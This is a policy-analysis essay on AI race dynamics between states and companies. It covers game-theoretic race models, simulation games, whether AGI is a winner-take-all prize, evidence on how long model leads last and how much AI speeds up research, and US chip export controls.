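Suppose two states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time and stays safe in 85 per cent of those wins, so its expected payoff is 0.69 − 0.12C. If its rival pauses, a state therefore prefers to pause too when C is above about 1.6. But if its rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, so it will pause only if C is above about 8.9.

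Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Their formulas give these boundaries for W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur | above 8.9 |
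| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | does not occur | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Subversion requires a fairly large lead. A leader that is far enough ahead can risk pausing even if its rival does not, while the follower has no chance of winning unless it races. When the states are closer together, pausing is too risky for the leader.

A higher C or a smaller prize moves the states towards a pause, whatever the lead. For two level states, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the point at which they can leave Preemption from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ lowers that point by about as much, and also lowers the start of Safe Harmony from 8.9 to 2.2, because racing becomes a less reliable way to win.

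When both states pause in the model, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, so the "pause" is a slow and perfectly safe race. An actual moratorium would give nobody the prize while it lasted, so a state that wanted the prize would find it less attractive than the model's pause. The parameter σ represents uncertainty about who will win, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1 in the formulas. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but that doubt would have to enter the model some other way.

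They think governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is weak evidence, because a declaration is easy to sign and most of these steps came before the present US administration took office. Nobody has measured whether any government puts C above 1.6 or any other threshold.

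An opinion column in The New Indian Express applies the model to Amodei's call to pace AI development. The columnist considers the call a case of Subversion because Amodei assumes that China will keep racing and wants export controls to hold it back. In the model, the columnist says, Subversion ends when the follower fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. That is correct, since a wider lead makes the follower even less willing to pause, but it also makes the follower less likely to win. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance that the follower wins and causes a catastrophe falls from about 5.7 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Chip controls could therefore reduce the danger without persuading anyone to stop racing.

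### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs behind a race also make it self-defeating. They accept two of these beliefs: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. They conclude that a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, of losing control over the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy.

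Each danger grows with the size of the prize. If one state is about to become able to overpower all the others, the others have reason to attack before it gains that ability. If the makers of an AI that can defeat any army lose control of it, they may be unable to stop it. A small group that commands such an AI may no longer need the consent of its own country's voters or courts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States.

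Katzke and Futerman therefore think that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and can cooperate if they reassure each other.

Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma instead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out that view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that a government can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and deterrence. The concession also holds in a stag hunt, so showing that the situation is a stag hunt doesn't by itself give a government a reason to stop racing.

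A harder objection to Katzke and Futerman uses their own assumption about survival. A government may believe that defeat would destroy its state as completely as a runaway AI would. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this government has W = 1 and C = 0, because losing and catastrophe are equally bad. If it is level with its rival, it prefers to race at a 15 per cent risk even when the rival pauses, and it would prefer to hold back only if the risk reached about 50 per cent. The trap therefore applies only to governments that fear losing control of AI considerably more than they fear losing to each other.

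There is a good case for treating extinction as worse than defeat. People can survive the defeat of their state, and later generations may regain independence, but extinction is permanent. Leaders may weigh the two differently from their citizens, though, since leaders could lose power or their lives in either case.

Racing might also be less dangerous than the argument assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the view that research on controlling AI depends on more capable systems to study. If so, slower development delays this research as well as the danger. Armstrong's and Roussel's models exclude this possibility because in both, slower development is safer by definition.

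### Races that take time

In these models, each side chooses once. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) let two states choose again in every period. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery, which may be the transformative AI that ends the race. Research can also cause a failure that harms both states. Both earn something from the knowledge they have in common, and the leader earns more from what only it knows.

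Without an agreement, the states race, though the follower may give up if it falls too far behind. They can also agree that the follower will stop its research and the leader will share one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either breaks the agreement, they go back to racing, so they need no outside authority to enforce it.

If everyday AI advances bring only small benefits, a follower that is far enough behind will stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If the benefits are larger, the follower will keep researching however far behind it is, unless it gets a deal. The leader will offer one only if the follower is close enough to be a threat. In one of their examples, the two states can reach a deal only when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one discovery, the follower would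 rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather not share. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

The losing state in that example loses 4 in every period after the race ends. When Stafford and Trager reduce this loss to 1, no bargain is possible at any gap, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore help cooperation in this model, whereas in Armstrong's a higher e never reduces the risk. The results differ because the states in Stafford and Trager's model can reward and punish each other before the race ends.

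Paying the follower to stay out works less well. As the gap widened, the leader would have less to fear and would eventually stop paying. The follower can foresee this, so it may refuse the money from the start. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the agreement.

Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers offered civilian technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. In their account, the superpowers made the offer because several states were close to building them. Some historians doubt that the United States saw the treaty as such a trade.

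They also dispute Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous. In his model, teams know exactly how far they must go to outdo one another, and the team with even a slightly higher score is sure to win the whole prize. Nobody knows in advance how much work transformative AI will take, so information about a rival should provoke less corner-cutting in practice than in his model. Information also lets each side see whether the other is keeping a bargain. Still, Stafford and Trager found cases in which a bargain holds even though the leader cannot see the follower's research, because secret research costs money and may cause a failure that reveals it.

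### What people did in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players divide into four teams, two for governments (the United States and China) and two for technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research capacity, without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Teams work towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

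Companies almost always raced each other when their research was public, but the race seldom stayed purely commercial for long. In most games, governments also raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. In what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "a large minority" of games, the two governments competed directly, often after nationalising a company. They give no exact counts.

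Players agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team ever delayed releasing transformative AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator nearly always offered the choice and many players knew a lot about AI risk. Often more than one team reached the goal on the final turn, so there was not always a single winner.

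These findings rest mainly on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The game may also have encouraged recklessness, because teams had their own conditions for victory, a disaster did the players no real harm, and everyone knew that the game would soon end. On the last turn, players have no reason to fear that others will stop cooperating later. The games are better evidence of how easily governments get drawn into a race between companies than of how much risk a real company would accept.

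### What the models leave out

No model here treats second place as a business with its own prices and customers. Armstrong and Roussel give the loser a fixed payoff. Stafford and Trager's follower keeps earning from its knowledge after losing, and in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) a cautious player that loses the final prize still earns something in each round. But these earnings can be small compared with the prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a game where a company earns at most 2.4 per round and the winner gets 100, so a company would need 42 rounds at the highest rate to match the prize. Whether second place pays is an assumption in all these models, and it largely determines their predictions about companies.

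The models also include no court that can enforce a contract. This is realistic for states, but companies are subject to law. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, a follower that overtook a perfectly safe leader would succeed with probability 0.7. A fine of 0.7 of the prize for any developer that fell short of full safety would make overtaking pointless and remove the risk. But 70 per cent of a prize that includes almost everything is more than any company owns, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage might refuse to pay, so a regulator would have to stop the unsafe project before it won.

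An agreement to share the prize could also reduce the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong's model to companies and considers a commitment to share very large profits. If the winner had to give a third of its prize to the loser, losing would be worth half as much as winning. That would lower e from 1 to 0.5 and the risk from 70 to 40 per cent. The agreement works only if the winner keeps to it, which a court might be able to enforce against a company but not against a state.

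Finally, none of the models contains players who are wrong about the prize. Roussel and colleagues list mistaken or differing beliefs about the danger as a subject for future work, and they describe a 2026 model from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that includes beliefs about costs and timing. A false belief about what the winner gets would matter at least as much. Suppose second place is actually worth 0.7, so that e is 0.3 and a lead of 0.3 should remove all risk. If both teams think second place is worth nothing, they act as though e were 1, and the risk is 70 per cent. The risk remains even if the leader knows the true value, because a follower that believes the winner takes everything will try to overtake any leader with a safety level above 0.3, and a leader that wants to stay ahead has to cut its precautions to that level.

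## Is reaching AGI first really a winner-take-all prize?

People who think the first developer to reach AGI will take everything are claiming that it will pull away from the others, that its lead will last, that the lead will bring dominance over a market or over other states, and that whoever comes second will get little.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so all four together are less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives the first claim a 70 per cent chance, and each later claim a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of a winner-take-all prize at about 24 per cent.

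In the commercial version of the argument, the winner takes nearly all the revenue from AI. In the military version, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

Reaching AGI first could be a winner-take-all prize commercially but not militarily, or the reverse. A company might take over the market for automated office work while its government remained as exposed to Russian missiles as before. Or a state might use a four-month lead to disable a rival's defences, even if customers could choose among five equally good models a year later. A short lead may be enough for a state because it has to use it only once, whereas a company has to keep its customers month after month.

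### Who believes it

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would help address the technology's risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reported that he had made a similar remark to CNBC in July. At a White House event later in September he went further, doubting that a country could come second rather than simply win or lose, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets (2026).

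Trump did not explain in those remarks what the winner would get. At another White House event, he warned that dominance in AI would mean dominance on the battlefield. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, agreed that the nation at the forefront of AI would become the leading military power (National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*). Treasury Secretary Bessent argues that keeping an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is a milder claim, because a lead can be worth defending even if the country in second place does fairly well.

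Company leaders have mostly talked about nations too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Some of these people would have a reason to say such things even if they didn't believe them. OpenAI, for instance, has opposed certain rules on copyrighted material on the grounds that they would hurt America's chances against China.

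The clearest statement of the commercial version is in a document Anthropic gave investors. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. A company raising money has good reason to make the prize sound large, but this forecast is dated, so it can be checked.

### How long a lead has lasted

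The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that first place had changed hands 17 times since then. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch published the finding in July 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

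Those figures are for individual models. A company can lead for much longer than seven weeks, because it often replaces its own best model. In the scores Epoch published with the finding, OpenAI seems to have held first place for most of the time from August 2025 to June 2026, starting with GPT-5 and ending with GPT-5.5 Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for about three weeks during that time.

The lead was small, though. In June GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. Some of the 17 changes may be noise, and the top companies may have been level for much of the time.

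Companies have changed places more on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a three-way tie for first place with Anthropic and Google, according to *A week of new models* in the newsletter aicentral. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third, so Google had dropped to fourth or lower. By mid-November Google had taken first place with Gemini 4 Carbon and then fallen to second behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

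Anthropic's forecast was about "companies" in the plural, and it may yet come true if it meant that a group of them would pull away from the rest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shared first place in April, and each has been at or near the front at some point since. Meta's third place in September is some evidence against a closed group, although Meta is neither new nor short of money. If the forecast meant that a single company would pull away, it looks wrong so far, since Anthropic was behind in 2023 and caught up within a year. The forecast also concerned the generations of models after 2026, which nobody has trained yet.

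### How far behind the followers are

A lead would matter less to rivals if they could reach the same capability soon afterwards. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind, or 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index. Edwards and Emberson likened the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that advance, so the lag in months depends a good deal on how one measures it.

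Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time was American. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated the lag at three to six months in its technical report, as aicentral noted. A developer may underestimate how far behind it is, and the low end of DeepSeek's estimate is shorter than any gap Epoch found.

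Epoch's scores do not show a clear trend in the gap during 2026. In late January, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, was 6.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. In mid-June, another such model, GLM-5.2, was 8.6 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. This 2.3-point increase is smaller than the margins of error. Qwen3.7-Max, a closed Chinese model from May, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

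However, followers may stay close partly because leaders let people use their models. One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. In April a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. A follower that relies on distillation will find it hard to get ahead, and a leader could widen the gap by keeping its best models to itself. The lags that Epoch measured would then be a poor guide to what happens at AGI, since the developer of AGI might never release it.

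### What second place earns

The software company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from software teams to many competing AI models, and those teams change models quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch, and Vercel puts a model's half-life at about six weeks.

Customers' ability to switch AI suppliers quickly could support either side of the winner-take-all question. If leads are short, quick switching prevents a leader from keeping its customers. But if one company stayed ahead for years, quick switching would let it win almost all of its competitors' customers within months. Easy switching therefore keeps a market competitive only while suppliers are close in quality.

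So far the best model has not come close to taking the whole market. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 received the largest share of spending through Vercel, at just over 14 per cent. About a fifth of teams were also using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, year-old model. A cheaper model is good enough for many jobs, which is presumably why Meta released one for repetitive tasks in November, at 10 cents per million input tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word).

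A leader can charge more, but perhaps not much more. OpenAI doubled its price per token when it released GPT-5.5. According to Artificial Analysis, the new model needed about 40 per cent fewer tokens for the same tests, so running them cost only around 20 per cent more.

Vercel's customers are software teams that chose a service designed to make switching easy. A bank that has spent a year fitting one company's model into its systems will switch more slowly, so the leader might keep it as a customer after losing first place. Still, these figures suggest that a company in second place can currently sustain a business, which in the race models means that the loser's share is well above zero.

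AGI could change this if it could do any job better and more cheaply than competing models. Customers would then have little reason to buy anything else, unless the winner charged too much or could not serve them all. Computing capacity probably matters, because a company with the best model but too few chips would have to turn away customers, who would then go to a competitor.

### When AI speeds up AI research

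Everything so far concerns models short of AGI. The main reason to expect AGI to be different is recursive self-improvement, which could widen a small lead.

Suppose two developers each improve their models by one unit a month, and the follower is four months, or 4 units, behind. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to double the pace of its research. Over the next four months the leader gains 8 units while the follower gains 4, so the gap grows to 8. The follower's AI then reaches the same level and doubles its pace too. The gap stays at 8 units, which is still four months of work at the new speed.

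In this example the follower's gap in capability doubles, even though its lag in time never grows. If the leader's pace had risen tenfold, the capability gap would have reached 40 units. The gap would not have grown if the follower could have used the leader's AI for its own research from the start, or copied the methods behind it.

Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. It had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

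That measures who does the work, and may be a poor guide to how fast it goes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the speed using access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

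METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not causing the current acceleration. It estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of that number. If the effects of the different causes add up, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Making one researcher faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount, because researchers also wait for experiments to finish and for computers to become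 free.

METR's estimate has other limitations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

The estimate still surprised some close followers of the subject. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment and had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times.

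### Are the leaders pulling away?

METR's findings make recursive self-improvement more plausible, but they cannot show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other leading developers, because METR studied only Anthropic. The others may also have doubled their pace. If so, the leaders may be pulling ahead of smaller developers but not of one another.

The public rankings offer a rough check. Google overtook Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index between early September and mid-November, when Anthropic was working at roughly double its old speed. Google may have sped up too, or Anthropic's faster research may not yet have reached the models it sells. The second explanation is quite possible, since METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Competitors presumably have unreleased models too, so nobody outside these companies knows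 how far apart their best models are, which is the gap that matters most.

A new method can speed up the whole field without giving its inventor a lasting lead. This seems to have happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures of capability, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. They had improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI had them early, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot soon made them too.

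Anthropic appears to worry that the same could happen again. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the redactions partly by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He also called the information commercially sensitive. If competitors could use such a roadmap, Anthropic's advantage lies partly in ideas they could copy, and it will shrink when a researcher changes jobs or another team has the same idea. An advantage from owning more computing power would be harder to copy.

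### Would the winner gain a decisive strategic advantage?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would let a state dominate the others. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level the leader can overpower a rival only one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader may need a much larger lead, such as level 30 against level 15.

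Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe used the history of earlier general-purpose technologies to argue that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. An army needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and even if an AI designs a better drone, factories still have to build it. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

A large lead may also be hard to build. Each increase in computing power and data seems to bring developers smaller gains, so advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. A state that falls behind can steal the leader's model. Observers generally put AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 protects against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

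An incident in April 2026 fits this concern. Anthropic investigated reports that a small private group had used a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to about 40 partners. The access began the day Anthropic announced the model (aicentral). This was less serious than theft, because using a model through someone else's account does not give the intruder a copy, but a hostile state would have far more resources than this group.

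If theft failed, a losing state could sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments to consider both if they believe a rival is about to gain control over them. They accept that AI may help companies improve their security, and they do not claim that theft, sabotage or bombing would be certain to stop the leader.

The best reply is that recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a large gap. Suppose developers normally climb one level a month and the follower is four months behind. If AGI raised the leader's pace to four levels a month, the leader would be 16 levels ahead by the time the follower reached AGI, more than the 15 in the example. If the pace only doubled, which is about what METR found at Anthropic, the lead would be 8 levels. The leader also might not need new factories if its AI could break into its rival's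 existing weapons and communications.

Whether research can speed up that much is disputed. Better algorithms might make it possible to find still better ones, or each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a sceptical analysis by the philosopher David Thorstad and a reply by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, and treat the matter as uncertain.

Another answer is that very fast progress makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI. In that case no state gains a decisive advantage, because no state controls the system that has one. This is a good reason to value first place less, but it does not make second place any better, and a government afraid of losing may race for that reason alone.

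They sum up their arguments by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma between two governments. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 and for mutual racing from 2 to 1, while mutual restraint stays at 3 and restraint alone at 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is right in the strict sense. But a government still gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and it gains 1 by racing if its rival races, so it has no reason to hold back unless it is certain that its rival will.

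The case for restraint would be much stronger if racing alone were worth slightly less than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a government would hold back if it thought its rival at least 67 per cent likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a government's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back, an effect these payoffs do not include. That argument may support their conclusion more strongly than their doubts about a decisive advantage do.

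### When the contest is zero-sum only in people's minds

Restraint can fail even if the prize is not winner-take-all, because each party acts on what it believes. A party may also reject a limit on AI without being sure that the winner takes everything. Suppose a limit is worth 10 units to a party but would leave it in second place. If the prize is winner-take-all, a company in second place loses 100 units and a state loses 300. Otherwise, neither loses anything by coming second. The company signs only if it thinks the chance of a winner-take-all prize is below 10 per cent, and the state only if it thinks the chance is below about 3 per cent.

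Both would refuse at the 24 per cent in the opening example, even though they would think the claim was probably false. A state also needs stronger evidence than a company to change its decision, because it has more to lose. Data showing that leads are short and customers switch might persuade a board of directors but not a defence ministry.

Believing that AGI is a winner-take-all prize can also help create the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races may convince its rivals that they must race too. Writing in 2025, they did not think states were racing to AGI yet, partly because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing. A year later, an American president said there would be no second place. Such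 statements give Chinese leaders less reason to expect American restraint, however large the prize really is.

Better evidence could weaken the belief that reaching AGI first is a winner-take-all prize. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of several developers' internal models, showing how many months each developer takes to match the best model and whether that lag is growing. Anthropic has said that other companies could regularly publish measurements like its own, although it admits that there is no standard method yet. If METR did the same study at Google and OpenAI and found that they had doubled their pace too, it would be harder to argue that one company was about to pull far ahead of the others. If only Anthropic had sped up, its competitors would have more reason to refuse any limit that kept them in second place.

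## Can a commercial lead in AI be kept apart from a military one?

A country that grows rich from AI can spend some of the money on its armed forces, and those forces can often use the same models its companies sell. Joanne Gowa described the general problem in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes both partners richer and frees resources that their governments can turn into military power. Allies benefit from each other's extra strength, but adversaries have each helped to pay for forces they may one day face.

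Suppose a sale of AI chips makes the seller's country 4 units richer and the buyer's country 10 units richer. If each unit the buyer gains reduces the security of the seller's country by 0.2 units, the sale is still worth 2 units to the seller's country. If each unit reduces it by 0.5, the sale leaves the seller's country 1 unit worse off, and its government has reason to block the deal. If the buyer is an ally and each unit it gains adds 0.2 units of security instead, the sale is worth 6. The chip company makes the same profit in every case. It has little reason to consider harm that falls on others, so the government usually has to be the one to stop a sale.

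Gowa expected trade to be freer among allies than between adversaries, especially when two great powers dominate the world and their allies have few other alliances they could join. She and Edward Mansfield tested this in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using data on trade between major powers over eighty years from 1905. Allies traded considerably more with each other, and the effect was stronger when there were two dominant powers.

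Nearly all the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so Gowa's reasoning suggests that trade in AI should divide along alliance lines. Amodei recommends that division in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become the dominant source of both military and economic power, and wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another while denying them to adversaries.

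### Allies that compete and enemies that trade

Governments have not always followed this pattern. Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined how the United States responded to Japanese industrial policy in the late 1980s. Japan was an ally, so its growth should have made Americans safer. But it was catching up economically while the Soviet threat faded, and Grieco thought a state in relative decline becomes more sensitive to others' gains. If he was right, American officials should have resisted Japan's progress in all three industries Mastanduno studied.

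| Industry | What relative-gains theory predicts | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | It refuses or restricts a joint fighter project that could help Japan build airliners | It went ahead, but withheld some software and secured about 40 per cent of production work for American companies |
| Satellites | It tries to stop Japan from sheltering its young industry | It threatened trade sanctions, and Japan opened government orders for non-research satellites to foreign bidders |
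| High-definition television | It helps American companies catch up with Japan's | It declined to fund a large support programme |

The theory fit the satellite case well, the aircraft case partly and the television case badly. Some officials worried about Japan's gains in television too, but colleagues who opposed government support for particular industries won the argument. American companies later developed a digital system that overtook Japan's analogue one, so the harm to the United States was smaller than the worried officials had feared.

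Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) looks at states that kept trading with likely opponents. Britain traded heavily with Germany until 1914, even as the two countries competed to build warships. The United States sold oil to Japan until the summer of 1941, although it had long considered war possible. Governments have reasons to continue such trade. A government that stops selling loses income at once, while its rival may find another supplier and may need years to turn its gains from trade into weapons. Cutting off trade can also be dangerous. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the United States stopped selling it oil.

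AI could shorten the delay between a commercial gain and a military one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, claims that a government could deploy a new targeting or hacking capability within weeks. The claim is more plausible for hacking than for drones, which factories still have to build. If it is right, the British and American governments' relaxed attitude to trade is a poor guide to AI.

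### How separable are the two uses?

Nearly every technology has some military use, yet states have managed to limit several of them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) uses two properties to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. If it is widely used in both, close inspection can reveal many other secrets.

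Arms control agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply integrated into both sectors, because inspectors then need access that no government wants to give. Missile silos are easier to limit because they have no civilian purpose.

Frontier AI is among the technologies whose military and commercial uses are hardest to distinguish, since a model that finds software flaws for repair can also find them for an attack. Some military uses can be restricted separately, for example by requiring a person to authorise a nuclear launch, but such rules don't restrict the underlying model.

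AI is already deeply integrated into the civilian economy, but its integration into armed forces is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, maintains that the companies developing China's most advanced models are all civilian and have little or no connection to its military. Both could be right, because an army can download an open-weight model without the developer's help. The fact that a developer is civilian is therefore weak evidence of where its models end up. Military integration is probably moderate but rising, which puts frontier AI close to the worst position on both scales.

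Counting chips doesn't help distinguish military from commercial uses of AI, because a count doesn't show who is using the chips. A limit on total computing power would avoid the need to distinguish them, but it would restrict hospitals and banks along with armies. The uses could become easier to tell apart if armies came to rely on specialised models running in separate buildings, because inspectors would then have something distinct to look for.

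### What chip controls give up and what they gain

Since October 2022, the United States has barred its companies from selling their best AI chips to China. Few policies show concern for relative gains so plainly, because American companies lose income and the purpose is to hold back a rival.

The rules in early December 2026 kept Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China but allowed the H200, one generation older, case by case. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a further rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for some shipments to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to companies based in China.

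Few H200s seem likely to reach China. Beijing has avoided them to develop its own chip industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, so both governments are giving up gains from trade. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, though its sales of less advanced chips to the region brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*).

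Congress was close to going further. On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As introduced, it also gave Congress 30 days to stop certain export licences.
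- The Chip Security Act would require a way to tell which country an exported chip is in.
- The Match Act covers chip-making equipment. It would press allied suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, to adopt American restrictions or face wider American controls. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

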